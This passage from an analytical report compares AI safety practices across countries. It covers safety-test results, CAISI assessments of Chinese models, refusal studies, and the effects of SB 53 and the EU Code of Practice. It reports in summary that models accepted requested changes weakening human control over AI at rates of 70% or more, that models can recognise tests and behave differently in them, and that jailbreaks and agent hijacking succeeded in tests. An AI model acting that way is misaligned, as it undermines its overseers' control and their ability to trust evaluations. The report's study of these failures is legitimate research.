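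Officials also seem to give some catastrophic risks less priority. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that humans might lose control of highly capable AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. State-linked testing does cover more than political content. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

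### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Settling the question would take evidence that would differ depending on which of the two explanations is correct. Another index of public documents would not provide that evidence, however many companies it covered.

| Evidence | If Chinese companies test less | If they test privately |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test records with dates, open to an inspector | Few results from before launch | Results about as extensive as those of the leading American companies |
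| The full contents of pre-release filings | Tests of what the chatbot says, and little else | Also tests for help with weapons, hacking and loss of control |
| Staff and computing power devoted to safety tests | A much smaller share than at the leading American companies | A similar share |
| A new law that makes companies publish their results | Long delays while companies run the tests | Older results appear quickly |

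The dates in the internal records matter as much as their contents. A company that starts testing only after an inspector contacts it could produce an impressive file within weeks, but it could not have used those tests to decide whether to release the model. The filings would be informative about chatbots but would not cover models that a company uses only internally. The shares of staff and computing power devoted to safety are easier to compare, though companies can inflate them by counting ordinary quality control as safety work.

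The EU's AI Office may be the body best placed to collect such evidence. It can demand information from any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. It could ask Alibaba, Mistral and xAI alike for every test for dangerous capabilities that they had completed on their newest model by the day of its release. Because the answers would go to a regulator, a company could show what testing it had done without making the results public.

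## Whether AI models from different countries behave differently in safety tests

Outsiders can test how a model behaves even if its developer keeps its safety work private. When Bisconti and colleagues gave the same office tasks to nine models, the safest and the least safe were both American, and American and Chinese models had almost equal average safety scores. US government testers, however, have found Chinese models much easier to misuse than American ones. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups tested different models for different dangers under different conditions.

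### Nine models in a simulated office

Bisconti and colleagues set up each model as an assistant that could read and edit files. They counted a failure only if the model left a file in a state they had defined in advance as unsafe. They tested each model on 155 or 156 cases.

| Model | Developer | Country | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | United States | 20.5% |
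| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | United States | 23.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | China | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | China | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | 41.7% |
| Devstral 2512 | Mistral | France | 50.6% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | ByteDance | China | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | United States | 92.9% |

Mistral's rate is 50.6% in the main results but 48.8% in the regional comparison. The calculations here use the first figure, and using the second would barely change the results.

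The American models average 45.5% and the Chinese models 42.5%, while the one French model, from Mistral, scores 50.6%. The calculation used for the invented countries gives a sum of 61 for these averages and 6,241 for the nine individual rates, so country accounts for about 1% of the variation. Nearly two-thirds of that 1% comes from the Mistral model. If the models were sorted at random into groups of the same sizes, the grouping would account for 25% of the variation on average.

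In 15 pairings of an American model with a Chinese one, the American model is safer in nine, which is close to what chance would produce. But when the Future of Life Institute's panel graded the companies, the American company scored higher in 13 of 15 pairings.

The 1% figure is fragile, however, because it depends heavily on the two models with very high rates.

| Models included | US average | China average | France | Share of variation between countries | Share expected by chance |
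|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 45.5% | 42.5% | 50.6% | 1% | 25% |
| Without Gemini | 21.8% | 42.5% | 50.6% | 22% | 29% |
| Without Gemini and Seed | 21.8% | 31.3% | 50.6% | 64% | 33% |

These two models could reasonably be left out, since both are "Lite" models, smaller and cheaper than their developers' best, and a comparison of flagship models would not include them. But Claude Haiku is also the small model in Anthropic's range, and it had the lowest rate of all. Mistral also accounts for most of the 64% in the last row. Without that French model, the figure for the remaining two American and four Chinese models is 28%, against 20% by chance. The data therefore show no clear gap between the United States and China, with or without the outliers, and they include only one European model, which is too few to draw conclusions about Europe.

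Bisconti and colleagues ran each case only once per model, and a model may respond differently the second time. If the cases were a random sample, a rate near 20% would have a margin of error of about six points either way. The four best models, two American and two Chinese, are therefore effectively tied.

### Company, model and type of test

Bisconti and colleagues conclude that provider-level factors explain more than geography does. Their data support the claim about geography better than the claim about providers. They tested only one model from each company, so their results can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did badly because of how Google works or because of something particular to that model. To attribute a result to the company, they would have to test several of its models and find them more like one another than like other companies' models.

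A second measure, the Safe Agency Score, accounts for models that look safe only because they rarely act. It is the share of harmless tasks that a model completes correctly, multiplied by the gap between how often it edits files on harmless requests and how often it makes the unsafe change. A model that makes every requested edit scores about zero, as does one that edits nothing. GPT-5.3 Codex did best with 68.5%, followed by GLM 5.1 with 62.7%, while Claude Haiku fell to 45.2%. American models averaged 37.9%, Chinese models averaged 35.3%, and Mistral scored 10.7%. Country accounts for about 13% of the variation in these scores, still less than would be expected by chance.

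Test cases that asked for changes that would weaken human control over AI had an attack success rate of at least 70% for every model. The rate averaged 93% for the American models, 94% for the Chinese ones and 90% for Mistral's. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that developers rarely train or test for this kind of request, since existing benchmarks hardly cover it. If so, the weakness is shared across the industry, and national habits would do little to explain it.

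Other tests can rank the same models differently. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks to find underlying traits that would explain the scores. One trait explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context. Strict refusal and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

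The models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. If developers in one country trained their models to refuse at the slightest doubt, that country would come first in a ranking based on harmful requests and last in one based on harmless requests that merely look suspicious. Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them, which limits what anyone can conclude from these scores.

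*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2…* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested four American and two Chinese models on language and images. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the most consistent. The other five, three of them American, each did well on some kinds of test and worse on others, and their results did not divide neatly by country. All six were highly vulnerable to deliberate attacks, and in the worst cases fewer than 6% of responses were safe.

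### American tests of Chinese models

The best evidence for a national pattern comes from a September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. It was published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models (NIST, 2025).

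That gap is far too big to be due to chance, but CAISI's next detailed results on safeguards were less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a Chinese open-weight model that refused most malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it through the emails, calendar entries and documents it handled as an agent. When CAISI's automated system devised new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

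GLM-5.2 did worse when the request was not openly malicious. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI's results show a gap between countries and considerable variation among Chinese companies.

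Two later assessments of Chinese models reached similar conclusions about hacking. The British and American institutes report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the safeguards on Moonshot's model did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.2's successor at Anthropic and bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

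This differs sharply from the office tasks, where GLM 5.1 and Claude Haiku had almost identical rates. The tests used different model versions, so Z.ai's safeguards may have changed. But two companies could also do equally well at one kind of safety and very differently at another.

### Downloaded models and protected services

CAISI tested the American models through their developers' cloud services, with the protections ordinary customers get, including filters outside the model that block dangerous requests or answers. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. CAISI warns that tests of that service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

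Filters alone could produce a large gap in test results. Suppose an American and a Chinese model each comply with 40% of harmful requests, and the American company's filter catches 90% of the harmful answers. A tester would get harmful answers to 4% of these requests from the American service and 40% from the Chinese model, downloaded and run without a filter, even though the two developers had trained their models equally well.

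CAISI's comparison is still sensible for someone worried about misuse. A criminal can download GLM-5.2, as CAISI did, and then alter it to remove its refusals. CAISI did not test altered versions, so its results understate how easily someone could misuse the model. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the developer's country, because the Chinese models it tested were open-weight and the main American ones were closed. A difference caused by the release method could therefore be mistaken for a national one. Testing Chinese open-weight models against American open-weight models, with no filters on either side, would help separate the effects of country and release method.

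The closed American models in CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 also came from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, both among the leaders in the Future of Life Institute's company grades. Including Google's Flash Lite or a model from xAI might have made American models look less safe. The Kimi K3 assessment cannot show a national gap in safeguards, because the institutes switched off the American models' filters to measure their full hacking ability.

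### Testers with a stake in the result

The American government is not a neutral judge of Chinese models. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), whose listed tasks include evaluating "adversary" systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", MeriTalk reported. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it competes with Z.ai for customers.

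A tester with a stake in the outcome can publish accurate numbers and still influence the result by choosing which models to compare, which dangers to test and which findings to put first. Outsiders can download the Chinese models and repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. They can't fully check the tests of malicious hacking requests, biological questions and hijacking, because CAISI keeps the questions used in those tests private.

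Still, CAISI published some results that count against a simple claim of American superiority, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks. Chinese researchers had the opposite national interest, yet those at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and the study led from Fudan ranked an American model first. The finding that DeepSeek's 2025 models had weak safeguards is therefore fairly secure, but the broader claim that Chinese models are less safe than American ones is much less secure.

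### Political content

Chinese developers have a clearer reason to behave alike on politics. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This difference is in the direction one would expect from Chinese rules, but the ratio doesn't show how common such answers are, since it could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%.

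In the China Unicom study *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used a test based on the Chinese government's list of risks for generative AI. For two groups of questions, they measured how often 14 models from five Chinese developers refused to answer.

| Group of questions | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
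| Violation of values | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Discrimination | 24% | 60% | 32% |

All 14 models refused most questions about values, but their refusal rates on questions about discrimination varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest refusal rate on values and one of the lowest on discrimination. This is roughly what one would expect if every Chinese developer prioritized the subjects that matter most to the state and made its own choices about the rest.

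The evidence has several weaknesses. Rates close to 100% have less room to differ, which may explain part of the narrow range. The values group mixes politics with subjects such as extremism, which American developers also train their models to refuse. Zhang and colleagues tested only Chinese models, so their study compares those models with each other but not with American ones. A low refusal rate is also not always dangerous, since DeepSeek-R1 answered about two-thirds of the discrimination questions and the researchers classed none of its answers as harmful.

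Counting refusals can miss other kinds of political control. A model can answer a question about a protest but leave out the deaths, or repeat the official account as fact. China's 5% limit on refusing permitted questions encourages answers over refusals on some political subjects, and a company could meet the limit with accurate but incomplete answers. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the answers with what is known about the event, and ask the same questions in Chinese and English in case the answers differ by language.

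### Why politics and misuse differ

Every Chinese developer of a public chatbot has to pass the pre-release filing, which emphasizes "core socialist values", whatever its managers think. Developers in the United States and Europe face no similar requirement. Chinese models should therefore resemble one another on politics and differ from foreign models, as in the hypothetical case where developers within each country scored nearly the same.

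For general misuse, no equivalent pressure is strong in one country and absent in the others. Companies everywhere want to avoid a scandal over a model that helps criminals, and they can read the same research on preventing misuse. But each company largely decides for itself how much to spend on prevention, so models from the same country can easily differ, as they did on the office tasks.

The Chinese list does not include help with biological weapons, but the leading American companies test for it voluntarily. This could explain why GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks fairly well but answered more biological questions than its American competitors.

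However, the official list can't be the whole explanation, because it also includes discrimination, on which Chinese models varied widely. Companies may expect a political failure to have far worse consequences for them than a biased answer. If so, adding biological weapons to the list might change little unless officials treated failures on that subject as seriously as political ones.

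## Whether national law is the cause of the differences

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had three of the four lowest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index, and all three companies started in 2023. They come from three different countries, so their youth could explain their scores at least as well as their nationality does. A comparison of national averages cannot rule out explanations like this one.

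### Causes other than law and culture

At least six other differences between companies could produce a gap between countries. Each would leave its own pattern in the data.

| Possible cause | Pattern it would produce | How it fits the nine companies in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | A company does more safety work as its models become more capable, wherever it is based | Fits the three leaders but not xAI, which trains some of the largest models |
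| Money and computing power | Safety work grows after a company raises money or gets more chips | Does not fit Alibaba, a huge company in the bottom four |
| Company age | Young companies start badly and catch up | Fits xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral but not Anthropic, which started in 2021 and came first |
| Open-weight release | A company does less for the models it gives away than for those it keeps on its servers | Hard to separate from country, since all three Chinese companies and Mistral release open-weight models |
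| Founders' convictions | Companies differ from their first model onwards, and habits follow people who leave to start another company | Fits Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety |
| Customers | Companies that sell to banks and hospitals document more than companies that sell to the public | Does not fit Mistral, which sells mainly to businesses and governments but is in the bottom four |

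Nine companies are too few to separate six causes statistically. Mistral is European, young, less well funded than the American leaders and known for open-weight models, so its low score fits at least four explanations. Culture could also affect safety practices through founders' convictions, without any law, so evidence that founders matter would not completely rule out culture.

A better approach is to find cases in which the law changes and most other things stay the same.

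### Before and after, with a comparison group

Suppose country X passes a law requiring developers to test for 20 dangers, while country Y does nothing. Researchers count how many of the 20 the average developer tests for.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X (new law) | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Country Y (no law) | 9 | 13 | +4 |
| Difference | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose developers in country X add six tests after a law passes, while developers in country Y add four without a law, perhaps because better tests became available. Developers in X would probably have added four without the law too, so its estimated effect is two tests. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and some of the research on the GDPR used a similar comparison. Looking only at X would give an estimate of six tests, and comparing the two countries only after the law passed would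 give three, because X started with one more test than Y.

The method assumes that X and Y would have changed by the same amount without the law. It also assumes that the law had no effect in Y, which is a serious problem for AI because nearly every frontier developer sells in both Europe and California. The more the law affects developers in Y, the more the comparison underestimates its effect in X. Suppose developers in Y added three of their four tests only because they also sell in X. Without the law they would have added one, so the law's true effect in X was five tests, not the two that the comparison gives.

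Companies may also prepare before a law takes effect. That raises the "before" figure and makes the law look weaker still.

### The same company in different countries

Comparing what one company offers in different countries rules out most other causes, since its founders, funding and age are the same everywhere. The early European cases mostly concerned privacy. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. The same week, it let users everywhere turn off their chat history, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

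Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, while Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the rules there were unpredictable. Its licences for Llama 3.2 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025 barred people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions.

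These cases are good evidence that law affects when and where a product is available, but poor evidence that it makes the product safer. Europeans got Bard four months late, but nobody showed that the delayed version was less dangerous. Meta released the same models everywhere else. It was also campaigning against EU regulation at the time, so it had a reason to blame the rules for its decision to withhold them from the EU.

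The most drastic restriction of 2026 came from the American government, which blocked foreigners from using Mythos and Fable. The block did not change how the models behaved. CSIS reports that Mythos's ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities had already led the White House to consider reviewing such models before release, something the Trump administration had not done before. A lasting market-driven culture cannot explain why American policy changed within about two months of one model's release.

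Chinese companies offer another comparison, because many of them both run a public service and release the same model for download. In January 2025, reporters at *Wired* tried DeepSeek's R1 model both ways. DeepSeek's own app would sometimes start to answer a politically sensitive question, then erase the text and suggest another subject. The downloaded model had no such filter and answered more freely, although it still sometimes repeated the Chinese government's position.

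Chinese rules on public services almost certainly explain the erased answers, since the underlying model was the same. The official line in the downloaded version is harder to explain. DeepSeek may have trained the model to satisfy the regulator and then released it unchanged, in which case Chinese law also shaped what foreigners downloaded. The model may also have picked up these answers from Chinese text in its training data, which would have happened without any law on AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a version that DeepSeek had trained only for foreign customers.

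### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral and Aleph Alpha from Europe, and Cohere from Canada. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign. The major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are not on the list.

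The split among American companies is hard to explain by nationality. The absence of Chinese companies is easier to explain that way, but not signing does not exempt them from EU law. The Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that a provider that does not sign has to show compliance by other means.

Signing also had practical advantages. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that already followed most of the Code could therefore get these benefits while changing little. If signatories turn out to be more careful than other companies, this may be because careful companies were more likely to sign, rather than because signing changed their behavior.

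So far, companies that signed the Code have not consistently ranked above those that didn't. Meta and Z.ai, which did not sign, ranked fourth and fifth in the Future of Life Institute's index. Mistral, which signed the whole Code, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, were in the bottom four. The institute collected its evidence before the AI Office could enforce the Code's duties, so a later edition might show a larger effect.

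### What changed in the safety frameworks

The laws led companies to write new documents. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major technology company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, less than two weeks before the law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI followed in May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its framework under Californian law and its public summary for the EU's Code. It defines systemic risk partly with SB 53's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

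OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is probably the best example of a law changing a framework's wording. Its new Frontier Governance Framework lists manipulation as one of four categories of serious risk. Critics noted that OpenAI had dropped the subject from its older Preparedness Framework the year before (Marchetti, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*). The EU's Code covers large-scale manipulation, while SB 53 mostly does not, so the European rule is the likely cause of its return.

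But OpenAI did not add a comparable set of tests with the new wording. It sets out three levels of risk each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, and none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but it means OpenAI could add the category without committing to any new tests before release.

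Some changes may also have happened without a law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added sections on harmful manipulation and on misaligned models to their frameworks during 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Those companies may have been responding early to the EU's Code, which was published that July after months of public drafts, or to new research on the same dangers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made this easier to examine by marking which passages of a framework derive from the Code, from SB 53 or from neither (METR, 2025).

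*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after test of SB 53, which requires large developers to explain any material change to their frameworks within thirty days. Zhu collected every public version of twelve companies' frameworks that could still be found and checked whether a reader could learn from the companies' own explanations which commitments had changed and in which direction. If the law worked as intended, fewer changes should have gone unexplained after it took effect.

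| Share of important changes that the company did not fully explain | Before SB 53 took effect | After |
|---|---|---|
| All companies that published an explanation | 60% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% |

The overall share rose slightly, but this compares three revisions before the law with five after it. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods, and they moved in opposite directions. Most of the companies do business in California, so there is also no proper comparison group. Zhu therefore draws no causal conclusion.

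The measure is also somewhat uncertain. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding, and no second person independently checked the results. Codings from different models mostly matched on what had changed, but less often on how well a company had explained the changes.

xAI is missing from the table because it published no explanation for any of the four revisions that Zhu traced. The last of them appeared in June 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, and contained 44 important changes. A duty to explain can do little if a company does not explain and nobody enforces the duty.

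Companies also influence laws. CSIS found that the strictest American state bills failed, while the more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed the bill that made them mandatory, so the frameworks helped produce the law.

A better test of SB 53 is already possible. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks shortly before the law took effect and published their reasons for all 780 scores. Researchers could score the current versions against the same criteria and compare companies the law covers with smaller or foreign ones it does not. The scores would still measure what companies promise to do rather than the tests they ran.

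### Anthropic's pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework since 2023. The new version dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. Of the 86 important changes Zhu counted, 56 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document, 4 strengthened one, and 26 were additions.

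According to Wu, Anthropic said in December that SB 53 would ensure that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The pause was not a transparency commitment, and Anthropic dropped it openly, explaining at length why it was loosening its unilateral promises. But Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the revision left out 27 of the 86 changes, including the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had published marked-up copies showing every change for five other revisions, but not for this one.

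SB 53 did not prevent the change, because it lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. The law might even have encouraged the change, because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework and, as Stelling and colleagues point out, what counts as a violation is unclear. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to make fewer and vaguer promises.

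That explanation is plausible but probably not the main one. Anthropic had already put its promises under SB 53 into a separate compliance framework, so it had less reason to weaken the older policy to avoid fines. And in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, OpenAI gave itself room to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar ones.

Competition explains more than national law does. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry (AI Productivity, *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, 2026). A company that expects its rivals to continue has less reason to pause, because it would lose customers while the danger remained. A law requiring every frontier developer to pause under the same conditions would have removed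 much of that problem. The lack of such a law may therefore have contributed to Anthropic's decision. But Anthropic's American competitors weren't subject to one either, so the lack of a law cannot explain why some of them had made weaker promises in the first place.

### Waymo and the Californian freeways

Driverless cars provide a much clearer case of a regulator changing what a company does. On 5 November 2026, three cars from Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

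Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides the same day in California, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order had no force in those three cities. Waymo kept carrying passengers on city streets and testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

The order is enough to explain why the rides stopped in California, but the cause is less certain elsewhere. Waymo may have feared that other regulators would issue similar orders, or wanted to protect its reputation. Its engineers may also have concluded that cars misreading a construction zone in California would misread one in Arizona.

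Waymo had paused freeway rides nationwide once before, in May. Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026) described the pause as Waymo's own decision, but KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying it had imposed "prior restrictions" after similar incidents on 18 May. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo also filed a recall with the federal road safety agency after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco area. State pressure, federal pressure and the company's own judgment all favored the pause.

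The November case also shows how badly a comparison group can mislead. The order affected driverless freeway rides in California, which it covered, and probably in Phoenix, which it did not. Because those rides fell to zero in both places, a researcher who used Phoenix as the comparison group would wrongly conclude that the order had almost no effect. A researcher comparing AI developers is likely to make the same mistake by treating companies outside Europe or California as unaffected by the laws there.

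The DMV was more cautious than the label "market-driven" would predict. It imposed its ban even though Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and the company's figures put injury-causing crashes 82% below those of comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The DMV focused on one specific danger, to people working on a closed road, and put the burden of proof on the company. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman as saying the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions".

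Even here, regulatory power has limits. The DMV could stop Waymo's freeway rides in a day but had no way to make the cars recognise a closed lane. After the May incidents, Waymo changed its software and gradually brought the rides back from late July, but its cars still drove into construction zones.

The California DMV's power came from the permit that a driverless car needs to operate in the state. California requires no permit to release a frontier AI model, so its attorney general can sue a developer over a broken promise but has no permit to withdraw. China requires a filing before a chatbot is released, which gives its internet regulator power closer to the DMV's. Californians presumably have the same attitudes to risk about cars and AI models, yet their state can take a driverless car off the road overnight and has no similar power over a model.

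## Whether AI safety practice is converging, and on what standard

OpenAI wrote a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both California and the EU. If developers also ran a single set of safety tests for every government, safety practices would differ less between countries, even if regulatory cultures did not. But companies could converge on a strict standard or a weak one, and they could write similar documents while following different safety practices.

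The best-known prediction was that AI safety practices would converge on the EU's standard. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) set it out in detail in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, almost two years before the EU adopted the AI Act. They thought companies would apply parts of the law worldwide and other governments would copy parts of it. They expected the law to affect companies most strongly in their work on "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They expected a weaker effect on credit scoring and government systems, because companies tend to build those for one region.

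This forecast remains largely untested because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Siegmann and Anderljung were less definite about the general-purpose models that frontier developers make, which the draft law did not class as high-risk. They suggested that developers might still design these models to meet some EU requirements, so that other companies' products based on them would comply.

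### The five conditions applied to AI

The size of its market still gives the EU influence over developers. Europe is too valuable for most large developers to abandon, but they can skip it for a few months or for a single product, as Google did with Bard and Meta with its multimodal models. Developers of open-weight models hardly have to make this choice, since Europeans can download a model from a company that has no office or paying customers in Europe.

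In their forecast, Siegmann and Anderljung counted regulatory capacity among the EU's strengths, but the AI Office started enforcement without enough staff to evaluate the most advanced models. A developer that doubts the office can check its claims has less reason to change its tests, in Europe or elsewhere.

The EU's rules are also no longer the strictest on every point. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU, so they did not expect American rules to spread in the same way. Congress has not passed stricter laws, but states have. Illinois requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices, while the EU's Code lets some developers do without outside evaluators. If audits become normal worldwide, that will be due more to Illinois than to the EU.

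Consumers meet the condition that regulatory targets cannot move away, but much of the danger now arises before a model has any consumers. The AI Act covers models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they trained them. A company that trains a powerful model in America and uses it only internally has no European customers to lose. The European market would also become easier to leave if compliance made AI products much worse and Europeans bought far fewer of them.

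Whether companies can sell different versions of a product in different markets depends on which part of the product a rule covers. Siegmann and Anderljung expected separate versions to be most expensive when a developer has to change a basic feature early in development and then maintain two systems.

| Part of an AI product | Can a developer vary it by country? | Likely reach of an EU rule |
|---|---|---|
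| The trained model | Only at high cost, unless light retraining is enough | Worldwide |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | There is little point, because one set of results describes every copy of the model | Worldwide |
| Filters, age checks and features | Easily, as on a website | Mostly Europe |
| Reports to regulators | Easily | Mostly Europe |
| Release date | Easily | Europe |

AI therefore falls between cars and websites. A developer can vary the service by region more easily than the model, so EU rules on testing should spread further than EU rules on what users see. There is little evidence of this yet. OpenAI put manipulation back into its framework, probably because of the EU's Code, but it did not commit to new pre-release tests for it.

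### Governments that learn from one another

Ben Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, doubts that the EU will lead at all. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) applies Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance. In this theory, governments that face the same problem, do not know the best solution and cannot set rules for one another watch each other's results and copy selectively.

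Crum gives three reasons why AI differs from data protection. Governments had long regulated privacy before the internet, whereas nobody knows the full range of AI's risks. AI companies may also want regulation more, because customers are unlikely to trust their products just because the companies vouch for them. And a few large companies may not dominate AI as they dominate the internet. The last reason is less convincing for frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

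The history of the computing thresholds supports Crum's view. The EU, California and New York all drew on President Biden's 2023 order, so the United States influenced the EU at least as much as the reverse. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to be more likely than the United States to copy the EU, but American states have come closer to the EU's frontier rules than China has.

The theory is hard to refute, however, because Crum allows that mutual learning may make policies alike or, where circumstances differ, leave them different. A better test would be whether governments change a rule after seeing how it worked elsewhere, but most frontier AI laws are too new to test this way.

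These laws have still spread quickly. At the end of 2023, the EU, California, New York, Illinois, Britain and Japan had no binding safety laws specifically for frontier models. By July 2026, all but Britain and Japan had passed one. These six governments form 15 pairs. If two governments without a law count as alike, the share of pairs that were alike fell from 100% to 47%. If they count as unlike, it rose from zero to 40%. The second count, which Holzinger preferred for early environmental policy, makes more sense here too.

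### Customers and investors

Customers could press developers in every country for the same evidence. A bank choosing between American, French and Chinese models can send each developer the same questionnaire. The number of such customers has grown fast. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) cites a McKinsey survey in which the share of organisations using AI in at least one part of their business rose from 55% to 78% in a year.

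Developers' safety work has not become both stricter and more alike, though it should have if these customers and investors had consistently rewarded caution. Meta rose in the Future of Life Institute's index while xAI fell, and four leading American companies weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Customers may still have cared about safety, but other pressures may have been stronger. Competition for customers can also make companies' promises more alike by weakening them.

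Some customers need fewer safeguards, because refusals that protect the public from criminals can also hinder the criminals' victims. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

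### Shared tests and shared science

Government AI institutes formed an international network in November 2024. The founding members included Britain, the United States, the EU and Japan, but not China. The members' first joint exercise compared how they tested a single language model, and by 2025 they were testing agents together. Such exercises can show whether differences between two institutes' results come from the model or from their methods. The British and American institutes have since published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

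The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science dropped the word "safety" from its original name after its British and American members had removed it from theirs. The change suggests that governments with different politics agree more easily on how to measure a model than on how safe it has to be.

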